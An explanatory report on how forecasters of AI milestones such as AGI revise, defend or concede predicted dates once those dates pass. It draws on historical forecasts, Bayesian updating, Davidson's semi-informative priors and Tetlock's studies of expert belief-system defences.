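# How forecasters respond when the dates they predicted for AI milestones pass

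## What it means for a predicted date to pass

Scientists, company founders and futurists have predicted dates for human-level artificial intelligence since the 1950s, and many of those dates have passed without it. In one of the most quoted forecasts, Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote that machines "will be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a ...". People often date the sentence to 1965, as RealClearBooks' *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) does. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early AI predictions to their original sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, a research funder, dates it to 1960. The twenty years therefore ended in 1980 or 1985, and machines could not do all the work that people did in either year.

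When a predicted date passes without the milestone occurring, some forecasters publish a new date and explain the change, others give a new date and never mention the old one, and a few say that they were wrong. In this report, a milestone is the event a forecast is about, such as human-level AI or a driverless taxi service. A forecast has lapsed when its date has passed and the milestone, as the forecaster defined it at the time, has not occurred. Two milestones come up often: artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people can do, and superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Writers define AGI differently, and these differences matter once a predicted date has passed. Resolution criteria guard against this problem by setting out in writing, in advance, how to decide whether the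 forecast came true.

Simon left no such test, and readers still disagree about what he meant. Muehlhauser doubts that he was clearly predicting human-level AI, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some manual work, some problem solving and face-to-face service. But comparative advantage concerns who should do which job, and people can have it even where machines are better at every job. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, reports Simon's illustration. If computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at dictation, firms will employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers. In the same 1960 essay, Simon predicted that the technical capability to replace people in "any and all human functions in organizations" would arrive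 in "much less than twenty-five years". He seems to have meant that machines would be able to do all of this work, and to have treated how employers would use them as a separate question. His forecast was consistent with offices still being full of people in 1985, but not with the lack of machines able to replace them.

### The forms a date can take

I. J. Good, a mathematician and cryptologist, made several forms of forecast between 1959 and 1970, all of them in Muehlhauser's collection. In 1959 he guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a window from about 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he gave a point date of 1978 for machines that would design better machines and set off an explosion in science. In 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine", his term for superintelligence,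 within the twentieth century. That puts his median date, the date by which a forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance of having happened, before 2001. By 1970 he had returned to a window, "c. 1994 ± 10".

Good's 1959 guess also carried a condition, "if it is done during the next 100 years". Conditional dates are natural when money is short. An engineer might promise a working machine ten years after a government agrees to pay for it, and if the government never pays, the forecast can't lapse. But most conditions are loose enough to argue about later. John McCarthy, another founder of the field, said in 1977 that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins coming first, and it is hard to see how anyone could name the day the field had them.

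Some forecasts give a date before which a milestone will not arrive. In 1960 J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist and computer scientist, cited a study group working on Air Force problems that thought it would be 1980 before machines alone could do much thinking of military significance. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that he expected little that was spectacular from imitating the brain's neurons "within the next decade or two", unless neurophysiology had a real breakthrough. The passing of the date does not count against a forecast of this kind. Only an early arrival can prove it wrong, and sceptics about AI run that risk.

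The modal date is the single most likely year in a forecaster's distribution, and readers easily confuse it with the median. Suppose that at the start of 2026 a forecaster spreads her belief about some milestone like this (the numbers are invented):

| Period | Chance that the milestone arrives in it | Chance that it has arrived by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 6% | 6% |
| 2027 | 14% | 20% |
| 2028 | 12% | 32% |
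| 2029 | 10% | 42% |
| 2030 | 9% | 51% |
| 2031–2035 | 25% (5% a year) | 76% |
| 2036–2050 | 14% | 90% |
| After 2050, or never | 10% | |

Her modal date is 2027, the most likely single year. Her median is 2030, because the running total reaches 50% late that year. She could truthfully name either. The median is later because the distribution is lopsided, since the milestone can't arrive before today but may be decades away. The later years together push the median past 2027, although none of them is as likely. The table also gives an 80% window from spring 2027 to the end of 2050, with 10% on earlier dates and 10% on later dates or never.

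*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a post by the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, reports that several newspapers made this mistake with real forecasts when they compared the group's old modal year with newer figures based on medians. In the invented table, the same mistake would make a forecaster who had changed nothing appear to have postponed the date by three years.

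### Lapse and error

If 2027 ends without the milestone, the hypothetical forecaster's modal date has passed. That alone is not an error, because she gave the milestone only a 20% chance of arriving by then. Her median date, the end of 2030, has an even chance of passing without the milestone, so that should not be much of a surprise either. She would have something to explain only if 2050 passed without it, because she put 90% on an earlier arrival. How far she should move her remaining dates after each year without the milestone is a separate calculation.

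Checking probabilities against events requires a series of forecasts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock checked experts' political and economic forecasts for calibration, which Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, explains as meaning that events given a 10% probability should happen about 10% of the time. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to each of ten unrelated events and none happens. If her probabilities were right, the chance of that is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%, so the result is only weak evidence against her. With twenty events the chance is about 1%, and the evidence is strong. AI dates rarely allow such a clear test, because most people predict only a few, and those predictions are not independent, since slow progress in the field will make them all wrong.

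A forecaster who writes that something "will" happen, without giving a probability, invites readers to take it as nearly certain, so one missed date is enough to show the forecast was wrong. It is therefore fair to call Simon's sentence an error. Good's forecast is harder to judge. His "more probable than not" left up to half the probability for later centuries or for never, so the missed deadline at the end of 2000 is weak evidence of a mistake. His window of 1984 to 2004 has also passed, but he gave no probability for it, so there is no way to tell how large that mistake was.

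Vagueness protects a forecaster better than caution does. In 1977 McCarthy said that AI would take "five to 500 years", a window that closes in 2477. Marvin Minsky, another early AI researcher, said in 1961 that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within a lifetime, which can't be proved wrong because he only said "may". At a panel discussion that year, Minsky offered bets on what computers could eventually do, and John Pierce of Bell Labs asked him, "how long do we have to wait?" The essay *On the Eve of Artificial Minds*, which makes predictions of its own, concedes that "it's easy to be wrong if you're specific". Tetlock therefore scored discrimination as well as calibration. Discrimination rewards people for putting probabilities near 100% on things that happen and near zero on things that don't. Collins points out that a forecaster who always hedges can be perfectly calibrated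 and still score badly on it.

The milestone can be vague even when the date is exact. In Scientific American, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted mobile robots by 2010 with minds "similar in many respects to those of a lizard", wording that leaves unclear which respects count.

It also matters whether the forecaster actually made the prediction. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying this, and Muehlhauser found good reasons to distrust the article, which also gave Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald". Minsky later recalled believing it would take between four and four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of him giving that range is from 1981.

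### What forecasters do afterwards

Suppose an engineer predicted in 2012 that anyone in a large American city would be able to hail a driverless taxi by 2020. When 2020 ends and most people can't, she can respond in several ways.

| Response | What it consists of | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Open revision | Publishing a changed date with the old date and the reason | "I said 2020. Bad weather is harder for the cars than I thought, so I now say 2032." |
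| Quiet revision | Giving a changed date without mention of the earlier one | "Every large city will have them by 2032." |
| Redefinition | Changing what counts as the milestone | "There is a driverless shuttle on a campus in Ohio, so I was right." |
| Timing defence | Claiming that the event is still coming and only the date was wrong | "It's happening. I was a few years out." |
| Near-miss defence | Claiming that the event almost happened | "One firm was weeks from launch when its money ran out." |
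| Blaming changed conditions | Claiming that something outside the forecast upset it | "I couldn't have known that the safety rules would change." |
| Dismissing forecasting | Claiming that nobody can make such predictions, or that the date never mattered | "Nobody can put a year on technology. I wanted to get people thinking." |
| Conceding | Saying that the forecast was wrong | "I was wrong, and so were my reasons." |
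| Leaving the field | Giving up the work or the subject | She takes a job in shipping and makes no more forecasts. |

Tetlock uses the term "belief-system defence" for an argument that keeps a theory intact after its prediction has failed. Examples include the timing and near-miss defences, blaming changed conditions, and dismissing forecasting. Such a defence may be true, since safety rules do change and firms do run out of money weeks before a launch. Listeners should be suspicious of a forecaster who makes these arguments after misses but never after hits.

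Other people sometimes defend a forecaster whose date has passed. RealClearBooks suggests of Simon that "maybe his mistake was only a matter of timing", and adds that a single smartphone has more computing power than all the world's computers of 1965 combined. That is decent evidence that Simon was right about the direction, but it is weaker support for his forecast, which included the twenty-year deadline.

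A forecaster can also revise before any date has passed. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project wrote in February 2025 that his median date for AGI was now 2028, "up from the 2027 it's been at since 2022", and named the colleagues whose argument had moved him. This is about as open as a revision can be, and the group has since published his medians back to 2018, when a forecast of his implied something like 2070. The group now defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at nearly all intellectual work. Good also revised early, moving his date from 1978 to about 1994 in 1970. Muehlhauser gives both dates but doesn't record whether Good mentioned the earlier one when he revised it, so it's unclear whether the revision was open or quiet.

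Some forecasters also plainly concede that they were too optimistic. At a conference in 2006, McCarthy said that the 1956 Dartmouth summer workshop, where AI research got its name, had fallen short of his expectations mainly because "AI is harder than we thought".

These are all responses by forecasters. Their audiences, meaning funders, investors, journalists and the public, choose whether to keep or withdraw trust and money. Forecasters' responses and audiences' choices need separate evidence, because an audience may keep paying a forecaster who has explained nothing or drop one who has admitted every mistake.

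### Who makes the forecasts, and what a miss costs them

AI researchers depend on grants and on the good opinion of other scientists. Drew McDermott wrote in 1976 that the field had always been "on the border of respectability, and therefore on the border of crackpottery". In 1984 he chaired a panel that introduced the term "AI winter" for the collapse its members feared if expectations rose too high. His colleague Patrick Winston had described the opposite pressure in 1982, saying that when money was hard to get, researchers became "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". A bold prediction can help one laboratory win a grant, but when the predicted date passes, other laboratories can lose their grants, even if they never predicted anything.

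Transhumanists hope to use technology to overcome the present limits of the human body and mind. Many of them expect a singularity, a point at which machine intelligence makes change too fast or strange to foresee. From the 1990s they met on mailing lists, and Muehlhauser attributes 18 of the 65 individual forecasts in one well-known collection to a close-knit group of futurists around those lists. They knew about earlier predictions. In *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, a post to one such list, a member shared forecasts from 1958 because the others were making so many of their own. Ray Kurzweil, the best-known futurist of this kind, expected in 1990 that a computer would beat a chess champion by 1998, according to the NZ Herald, and IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997. His date for computers that outsmart the most intelligent humans is 2029, which has not yet arrived. If a predicted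 date passes, transhumanists are probably less likely to lose money than to lose a hope, in some cases the hope of living to see the event.

Company leaders risk losing investors, customers and staff when a date they predicted passes without the milestone. Moravec wrote in Scientific American of "scores of start-up companies" that had gone out of business pursuing versatile robots, and of researchers who had grown disheartened. But an early date also attracts investors and staff, so an executive may have reason to announce one she privately doubts.

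Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus are websites where members of the public enter probabilities on questions with written resolution criteria. A platform's reputation depends on its record of accuracy and on whether its criteria can still settle a question when the date arrives and people disagree about what happened. Professional forecasters' reputations also depend on their scores. In a master class that Edge (2015) published, Tetlock said that he trained his forecasters and put them into teams, and that the teams of "superforecasters", his best performers, did much better than ordinary teams or prediction markets. A missed date does very little harm to a professional forecaster's reputation if the probability was modest, but a long run of confident misses would leave people with no reason to consult them.

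## How much a passed date should change a forecast

When a predicted date passes without the milestone, the forecaster has learned something, and Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the amount by which her beliefs should change. She takes each view she thought possible and multiplies her belief in it by the chance, if that view is right, of what has now happened. Then she rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. In symbols, with H for one of the views and L for the lapse:

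P(H | L) = P(L | H) × P(H) ÷ P(L)

P(H) is her belief in the view beforehand, P(L | H) is the chance of a lapse if the view is right, and P(L) is the chance of a lapse averaged over all the views. P(H | L) is her belief afterwards.

Suppose a forecaster considers two views of AI equally likely, and 2030 ends without human-level AI. She had put the chance of reaching it by then at 80% under the fast view and 10% under the slow view, so her overall forecast was 45%.

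| View | Belief before | Chance of a lapse if the view is right | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 50% | 20% | 10% | 18% |
| Slow | 50% | 90% | 45% | 82% |

The products add up to 55%, which is P(L). Dividing each by 55% gives the last column. She should keep some belief in the fast view, because it gave this outcome a one in five chance. How much she keeps also depends on her starting probability. If she had given the fast view 90%, she would still give it 67% after the lapse. Two honest people can therefore disagree about which view is more likely after the same missed date, although both should have moved towards the slow one. Tetlock found that experts tended to move less than their own earlier probabilities required.

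*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson's 2021 report for the Open Philanthropy Project, shows what goes wrong when people never change their beliefs. In its example, Alex gives 50% to the theory that each press of a red button has an even chance of making a popping sound, and 50% to the theory that the button can't make a sound. He never changes these weights, so he gives every press a 25% chance of a pop. That implies a 58% chance of at least one pop in three presses, yet he is 50% sure that the button will never pop. If he had changed his weights after each silent press, he would have put the chance at 44%, and the contradiction would have disappeared. A forecaster who had some doubt beforehand, and says after every missed date that her view of the field hasn't changed, is making the same mistake.

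### Choosing between two forecasters

Audiences can use the same rule to decide which forecasters to trust. Suppose one forecaster gave a milestone a 20% chance of arriving by some date, another gave it 2%, and the date passes without it. The first gave this outcome an 80% chance and the second gave it 98%, so it favours the second by 98 to 80, or about 1.2 to 1. Someone who trusted them equally should now put about 55% on the second being the better guide, only slightly more than the original 50%. Ten independent outcomes like this favour the second by about 7.6 to 1.

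An arrival would count for much more, favouring the first forecaster by 20 to 2, or ten to one. A single arrival after ten lapses would therefore still leave her slightly ahead. An audience that stops listening to her after the third or fourth lapse, because she "keeps getting it wrong", is treating a 20% forecast as a claim that the milestone will arrive on time.

If she had said 90% instead of 20%, one missed date would favour her rival by almost ten to one, more than all ten did at 20%. The penalty should therefore depend on how confident she was, and also on whether the forecasts were independent, which forecasts about AI rarely are. If ten forecasts must all succeed or fail together, ten missed dates provide no more evidence than one.

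### How long the remaining wait should be

When a predicted date passes without the event, the forecaster needs a new one. Suppose that at the start of 2000 her median was ten years away, and the event had not happened by the start of 2010. Her new median depends on how she thought the event would arrive.

She may have thought that the chance was the same every year and that she knew what it was. A median of ten years implies a yearly chance of about 6.7%. Because she was already sure of that rate, ten years without the milestone give her no reason to change it, and her median is still ten years away.

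More often she won't know the rate. The yearly chance might be 20% or it might be 1%, and each year without the event makes the low rates more believable. If she spreads her belief over the possible rates in one convenient way, the chance that nothing happens in the first t years is 10/(10+t), which gives her original median wait of ten years. After ten years without the event, the chance of nothing in a further t years becomes 20/(20+t), and the median wait doubles to twenty years.

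The forecaster may instead have been sure that the event would come within twenty years, with every year equally likely. If ten years pass without it, the remaining ten are still equally likely, and the median wait has fallen from ten years to five. This assumption suits events with a deadline, such as Davidson's example of the next British general election.

| Belief about arrival | Median date in 2000 | Median date in 2010 | Remaining wait in 2010 | How fast the date recedes |
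|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, known yearly chance | 2010 | 2020 | 10 years | One year per year |
| Unknown rate | 2010 | 2030 | 20 years | Two years per year |
| Even spread over twenty years | 2010 | 2015 | 5 years | Half a year per year |

Engineers who study how parts wear out call these patterns positive and negative ageing. According to *On ageing properties of lifetime distributions* (2021), a component shows positive ageing if its remaining life shrinks as it gets older and negative ageing if its remaining life grows. Lindy's law, the observation that technologies which have lasted a long time tend to last longer still, is a case of negative ageing. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signs of alien technology might last, assumes that expected remaining life is a fixed multiple of age and derives from this a power law, a curve with the same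 kind of long tail as 10/(10+t).

The unknown-rate curve has a longer history in forecasting. In the eighteenth century, the mathematician Laplace proposed that after n trials without a success, the chance of success on the next is 1/(n+2). When the rule is applied to a period of time, the answer depends on how the time is divided into trials. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) imagine a region that has gone a decade without an earthquake. If the decade counts as one trial, Laplace's rule gives a 67% chance that the next decade will be quiet too. If it counts as ten yearly trials, the chance is 52%. Their corrected formula gives 50% whatever the unit. After T years without the event, it puts the chance of none in the next t years at T/(T+t). The forecaster with the unknown rate was therefore reasoning in 2000 like someone who had already watched for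 ten years without seeing the event.

For a research goal that nobody has reached, an unknown rate is usually the most natural of the three assumptions. But Sevilla and Erdil warn that the corrected formula does badly when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the observation period is short. Davidson gives the example of a building that has stood for a month. Nobody should expect it to come down within another month, because most buildings last for years.

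### When a receding date is unjustified

The median date moved later in all three cases, even in the one with a deadline. This always happens when a forecaster learns only that the event hasn't happened yet, because ruling out the early dates leaves only the later ones. A receding date alone therefore does not prove that anyone is irrational, even for fusion power, which has been predicted to be a few decades away for a long time. But the speed at which the date recedes can be unjustified.

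If a forecaster has published her whole distribution, anyone can check whether she has changed her forecast by the right amount. At the start of 2026, the invented forecaster's median was late 2030, and she gave a 20% chance of arrival by the end of 2027. If 2027 ends without the milestone, she should remove that 20% and divide the rest of her probabilities by 0.8. Her chance for 2028 rises from 12% to 15%, and her median moves to the autumn of 2032. If she announces in January 2028 that her median is now 2040, the two years without the milestone explain only about two years of the change, and she should explain the other seven or eight. If she still says 2030, she should explain that too, because she must have seen evidence that the milestone will come sooner than she had thought.

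A forecaster is clearly unjustified in pushing a date back while keeping a model that implied the date would not move. Suppose an engineer says that her machine is ten years away because five stages of work remain, each taking two years. Her reasoning implies that the wait should shrink as the years pass. If ten years later she still says that it is ten years away, she should be able to name the stages that overran. If she can't, the stages were never the real basis of her forecast. Similarly, someone who was sure a milestone would arrive within twenty years gave no probability to any later date. Once the twenty years are up, she can give a new date, but it has to come from a new model, and she should admit that the old one failed.

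Forecasters who publish only medians can be tested more crudely, by counting misses in a row. If a forecaster's probabilities are right, the chance that three median dates in a row pass before their milestones are reached is one in eight, and the chance of five in a row is about 3%. Five such misses are fairly strong evidence of over-optimism in a forecaster picked at random. They are weaker evidence if she was picked because of her misses, since about three in a hundred well-calibrated forecasters would miss five in a row by luck.

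She also shouldn't be able to predict her own change of mind. In the example of the fast and slow views, an arrival by 2030 would have raised her belief in the fast view to 89%, and no arrival by then lowers it to 18%. The chances of these outcomes were 45% and 55%, so the weighted average is the 50% she started with. If she already expects that next year's news will persuade her of the slow view, she should move towards it now.

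### What can be learned before the date

Waiting for the final date is a slow way to find out who was right. Suppose that in 2026 the fast view implies an 80% chance of human-level AI by 2040, including a 2% chance by the end of 2028, and the slow view implies a 10% chance by 2040 and almost none before 2029. If 2028 ends without human-level AI, a forecaster who gave the fast view a 50% chance of being right should lower that to only about 49.5%, because both views implied that human-level AI was very unlikely by then.

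Forecasters can also use an intermediate marker, such as whether an AI system can, by the end of 2028, carry out a year of laboratory research without help. Suppose the marker has a 90% chance of appearing on the fast view and a 30% chance on the slow one (these numbers are also invented). If it doesn't appear, belief in the fast view falls from 50% to 12.5%. That is a larger drop than the passing of the final date would have caused, and it comes twelve years sooner. If the marker does appear, belief in the fast view rises to 75%. Several markers provide more information than one, as long as they aren't all versions of the same thing.

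A marker is only useful if the two views disagree about it. Kurzweil's chess forecast came true, but someone who thought human-level AI was a century away could have made the same forecast, so its success did little to support his date of 2029. Forecasters also need to write down beforehand what each view implies about a marker, or they can later decide that the markers they missed were unimportant. The AI Futures Project's estimates of how closely events are keeping pace with *AI 2027* depend on markers of this sort.

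Davidson thinks that where good markers of progress exist, people should use them instead of any rule based on how long they have waited. The number of transistors on a chip rose steadily for decades, so engineers could extend the trend to predict when it would reach a given level. A large settlement on Mars would need years of visible preparation, so until that begins, the chance of one in the near future is close to zero, however long people have hoped for it. In such cases, he suggests forecasting when the first clear signs will appear.

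### Estimates based on the failure of AI to arrive so far

Davidson designed his own estimate for the opposite situation, where a forecaster distrusts the markers. He imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received only yearly figures for research effort and computing power, along with the news that nobody has built AGI. He defines AGI as a program, or set of programs, that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. He then asks what probability this person should give, at the end of 2020, to AGI by 2036.

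Laplace's rule gives 20% if each of the 64 years since 1956 counts as a failed trial. But it also implies that in 1956 there was a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and a 91% chance within ten, which nobody should believe of an ambitious research project. Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose the first-year chance of success, based on comparable projects. He calls the result a semi-informative prior. A prior is what one believes before looking at the detailed evidence. If the first-year chance is 1/N, then after n years of failure the chance for the next year is 1/(N+n). This is the unknown-rate case with a different starting wait.

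The table shows how 64 years of failure to build AGI should change the forecasts of people who started with different expectations. The last column is for someone who also initially saw a 20% chance that AGI is impossible.

| Chance in the first year | Yearly chance after 64 failures | Chance of AGI by 2036, if it is possible | Belief that AGI is impossible, up from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1/74 | 18% | 67% |
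| 1/100 | 1/164 | 8.9% | 29% |
| 1/300 | 1/364 | 4.2% | 23% |
| 1/1000 | 1/1064 | 1.5% | 21% |

The absence of AGI by 2020 should have greatly changed the forecasts of people who expected it within a decade or so, but hardly changed those of people who expected it to take centuries. So sixty years of failed attempts are a poor reason to think AGI very unlikely by 2036. Anyone who gives it a 1% chance of arriving by then must have thought from the outset that the problem was extremely hard, and the missed dates add little support for that view.

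Davidson's preferred first-year chance is 1/300, within a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. He draws on several kinds of precedent, including eleven major scientific and technical achievements that took a median of 75 years, but calls all of these arguments fairly weak. He also tries counting each 1% increase in total research effort, or in the computing power behind the largest AI system, as one trial. Both were growing fast, so these methods fit many more trials into the years before 2036. His central estimate of the chance of AGI by then rises from 4% to 8% using research effort, and to 15% using computing power. Averaging over the methods, with some weight on AGI being impossible, he arrives at about 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

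He also calculated that the 8% would drop to 4.6% if 2025 ended without AGI. Most of that drop comes from having fewer years left before 2036. Because he published the figure in advance, readers could see how much five years without AGI should change the forecast under his assumptions.

A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a post explaining the report, called the framework "useless" and argued that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial" at building AGI, let alone to give it a probability. The simple model does imply that AGI was likelier in 1957 than in any later year, which is odd. Davidson replies that the way the chance changes over time matters less than it seems. He tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order, so that the chance starts near zero and climbs. After about fifty years, these models agreed with the simple one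 to within a factor of two.

That reply works only for someone who has no idea how many steps are left. By Davidson's own figures, which use Laplace's generous starting odds, a problem that researchers have failed to solve since 1956 has a 20% chance of being solved by 2036. If three such problems remain, and they are unrelated, the chance of solving them all by then is 0.8%. Davidson thinks treating them as unrelated is unrealistic, but even a rough list of what is missing is better evidence than the number of failed years.

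Another worry is that a method like this would give respectable odds to finding the philosopher's stone. Davidson answers that alchemists started much earlier, that few people now work on the problem, and that most experts think it impossible, all of which would lower the odds. This is fair, but it also means that the forecast depends mostly on the forecaster's judgement about the inputs. Davidson accepts that these judgements may be too rough to reflect a small change in the definition of AGI, which is a serious weakness if people start to argue about whether AGI has already arrived.

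The choice of starting year gives a forecaster even more room to adjust the forecast. Davidson considers starting the count in 2000, on the grounds that computing power comparable to the brain's only became affordable around then. With his high-end assumptions about research effort, this raises the chance by 2036 from 15% to 25%, because most of the failures no longer count. The argument may well be right, but a forecaster who adopts it only after her date has passed is using it as a belief-system defence.

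One commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* thought the dates should be earlier for a different reason. More people care about AI timing as AGI approaches, so a randomly chosen one of them probably lives shortly before it arrives. If their number grows exponentially, half of them live within the last doubling. But interest in AI has surged before, and a researcher at the crowded conferences of the early 1980s could have used the same reasoning to conclude, wrongly, that AGI was near.

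Davidson deliberately tells the isolated person nothing about what AI systems can do. This is his largest omission, and he says that some people will consider such evidence the most important. In 2021 he thought the best systems were still so far from human ability that AGI within the next few years was less likely than his figures implied. AI systems have improved greatly since then, so the same omission could now make his near-term figures too low.

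## Interviews with experts after their predictions failed

Philip Tetlock studied how much experts' beliefs change after a missed prediction. He collected predictions from people who studied politics for a living, waited for the outcome and then questioned them again. He published one set of results in *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses* (1998). In the second of its two studies, experts made five-year predictions about the Soviet Union (38 experts), South Africa (26) and Canada (29). During those years, the Soviet Union broke up (1991), South Africa elected its first majority government (1994), and Quebec's voters rejected independence by about one percentage point (1995).

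Tetlock reached about 78% of the participants for the second round. He asked them to rate on a nine-point scale how strongly they agreed with each of several explanations of what had happened.

| What the experts rated | Experts who had been wrong | Experts who had been right |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions behind the forecast had changed | 6.9 | 3.7 |
| The timing was off | 6.1 | 4.5 |
| Political forecasting is not worth taking seriously | 7.2 | 4.2 |
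| Confidence in their own understanding | 6.5 | 6.8 |

The two groups were almost equally confident that they understood the country. They differed over whether the test had been fair.

The high rating for changed conditions can be reasonable, because many of the forecasts were conditional, and a forecast is more likely to fail when its conditions aren't met. The gap between the two groups' ratings for the difficulty of forecasting is harder to justify, because politics was equally predictable for both. A miss is some evidence that a subject is hard to predict, so the experts who had been wrong could reasonably have given a slightly higher rating. But someone who decides that nobody can predict a country's politics should also become less sure that she understands it, and the last row shows little sign of that. An expert can understand how something works without being able to predict when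 it will happen, as geologists do with earthquakes, but an expert who takes that view of politics should not have made a confident five-year prediction.

Experts who had been wrong were also more inclined to say that the outcome they predicted had almost happened. Canada was the exception, probably because the referendum was so close that even experts who had correctly expected Quebec to stay could easily agree that it had nearly left. South Africa was the exception for the timing defence, perhaps because experts who had expected white rule to survive could hardly say, after the 1994 election, that they had only got the date wrong.

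Experts with a high need for closure, who liked definite answers and simple explanations and disliked ambiguity, relied most on the defense that their predictions had nearly come true. But in the paper's other study, when Tetlock asked about moments when history might have taken another course, experts of this type rejected the possibility if it threatened a theory they held. For example, a scholar who believes that nuclear deterrence made war impossible has a reason to deny that the Cuban missile crisis almost started one. The same scholar may insist that events nearly went the other way when her own prediction fails. Either opinion about the role of luck is reasonable, but she can't honestly choose between them based on which one protects her theory.

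The study is limited because its 93 experts were predicting the futures of only three countries, and everyone who studied the same country faced the same events. Tetlock's later work covered many more countries.

### The seven defences

Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes a project of almost twenty years in which experts rated the likelihood of three possible outcomes for each question, such as whether a government would keep, lose or strengthen its position at the next election. The experts typically had a doctorate and about twelve years' experience. Collins reports that they barely did better than someone who gave each outcome a one in three chance.

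Experts' accuracy depended little on experience or on whether they were forecasting in their own field, but it did depend on how they thought. Tetlock used the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's terms to divide experts into "hedgehogs", who know one big thing and apply it everywhere, and "foxes", who know many small things and distrust grand theories. Most people fall somewhere between the two. Foxes were more accurate, and hedgehogs did especially badly on long-term forecasts.

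Steve LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of the book lists seven belief-system defences that the experts used when their forecasts failed. The table applies them to an invented expert who predicted that Quebec would be independent by 1997. The last column gives the sort of evidence that would justify each defence.

| Defence | What she might say | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The test was flawed | "I said Quebec would go if Ottawa offered nothing, and Ottawa offered something." | The condition is in her original forecast. |
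| An unlikely shock intervened | "The economy frightened people off." | Support for independence fell when the bad news came. |
| Near miss | "It lost by one percentage point." | The margin is on record, whatever she thinks of it. |
| Timing | "Quebec will go. It needs one more referendum." | Support is still growing. |
| The future is unpredictable | "Politics turns on accidents." | She said so before the vote, and gave modest probabilities. |
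| It was the right mistake | "Better to prepare for a break-up that never comes." | She said beforehand which error would do more harm. |
| Bad luck | "I gave it 70%, and this was the other 30%." | About 70% of her other 70% forecasts came true. |

Both foxes and hedgehogs used these arguments, but hedgehogs relied on them more. Collins remarks in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that people who began by thinking themselves good forecasters ended up sounding like sceptics about forecasting in general. He also writes that experts often said a near miss should not count against them, but almost none of them made that allowance for a rival.

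Tetlock cautioned that a defence may be correct, so he built several of them into his scoring. Giving partial credit for near misses helped the hedgehogs more, because they had more misses to excuse, but only an implausibly generous allowance brought them level with the foxes. Adjusting for the difficulty of the questions helped both groups. He also adjusted the scores for experts who thought one kind of error worse than another, and the gap between the groups remained. Disputes over whether an event had refuted a forecast didn't explain the gap either, since foxes raised them about as often as hedgehogs.

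Some hedgehogs replied that accuracy had never been their aim. One spoke of needing to "woo dumb-ass reporters who want glib sound bites". This may be why people make bold predictions in public, but Tetlock found that the motive was unrelated to the experts' accuracy or to whether they were hedgehogs. The adjustments show that the excuses together did not fully account for the hedgehogs' poor record, though they can't show whether any particular excuse was false.

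### How far the experts changed their minds

Tetlock also used Bayes' rule to calculate how much each expert should have changed their confidence in their own view. He based this on the experts' earlier estimates of how likely an outcome was if their view of the situation was right, and how likely it was if a rival view was right. When events went against them, foxes made 59% of the required change and hedgehogs 19%, and some hedgehogs became more confident in the view that had just failed. When events went their way, according to LeCompte, foxes made 60% of the required change and hedgehogs 80%.

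The next table shows the effect by applying Tetlock's averages to the earlier example of the fast and slow views of AI, where the forecaster starts at 50% and waits to see whether human-level AI arrives by 2030. In the table, the fast view is her favourite.

| | Belief in the fast view after a miss | After a hit | Average, weighted by the chance of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 18% | 89% | 50% |
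| Average fox | 31% | 73% | 50% |
| Average hedgehog | 44% | 81% | 61% |

Foxes learn too slowly, but equally slowly from results that favor their theory and results that count against it, so on average their belief ends up where it started. Hedgehogs accept most of the favorable results and little of the unfavorable ones. The hedgehog in this example can therefore expect to become more confident after 2030 than she is now, although she has no evidence yet for either view. Over a career of mixed results, someone who learned this way could grow increasingly sure of a theory that was doing no better than its rival.

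Some experts must have had good reason to change their views only slightly after a failed prediction, because other news over the five years had supported their theories. But this is a poor explanation of the hedgehogs' average, since there is no reason why favourable news should have turned up mainly in cases where their predictions had failed.

LeCompte also mentions that experts tended to give probabilities as though their own view was certainly right, which makes the required change larger. In the example, such a forecaster would announce an 80% chance of human-level AI by 2030, the figure the fast view implies, although her doubts about that view lower her actual estimate to 45%. After a miss she can sincerely say that she always had doubts, but nobody who read her forecast could have known about them.

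### Misremembered forecasts

Many experts misremembered their forecasts. They recalled giving higher probabilities to what happened than they had, and they recalled their rivals' forecasts as less accurate than they were. Hedgehogs did this more than foxes. Tetlock observed that it is difficult to persuade people they were wrong if they think they were right. One hedgehog suggested that the habit might be useful because it unclutters the mind.

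Misremembering a forecast can distort a forecaster's beliefs as much as a bad argument can. Suppose the forecaster wrote before the date that the fast view implied an 80% chance of human-level AI by 2030, but now remembers the figure as 60%. If she applies Bayes' rule correctly to the number she remembers, her belief in the fast view falls to 31% instead of 18%. This is the same result the average fox reached, even though she has made no excuses.

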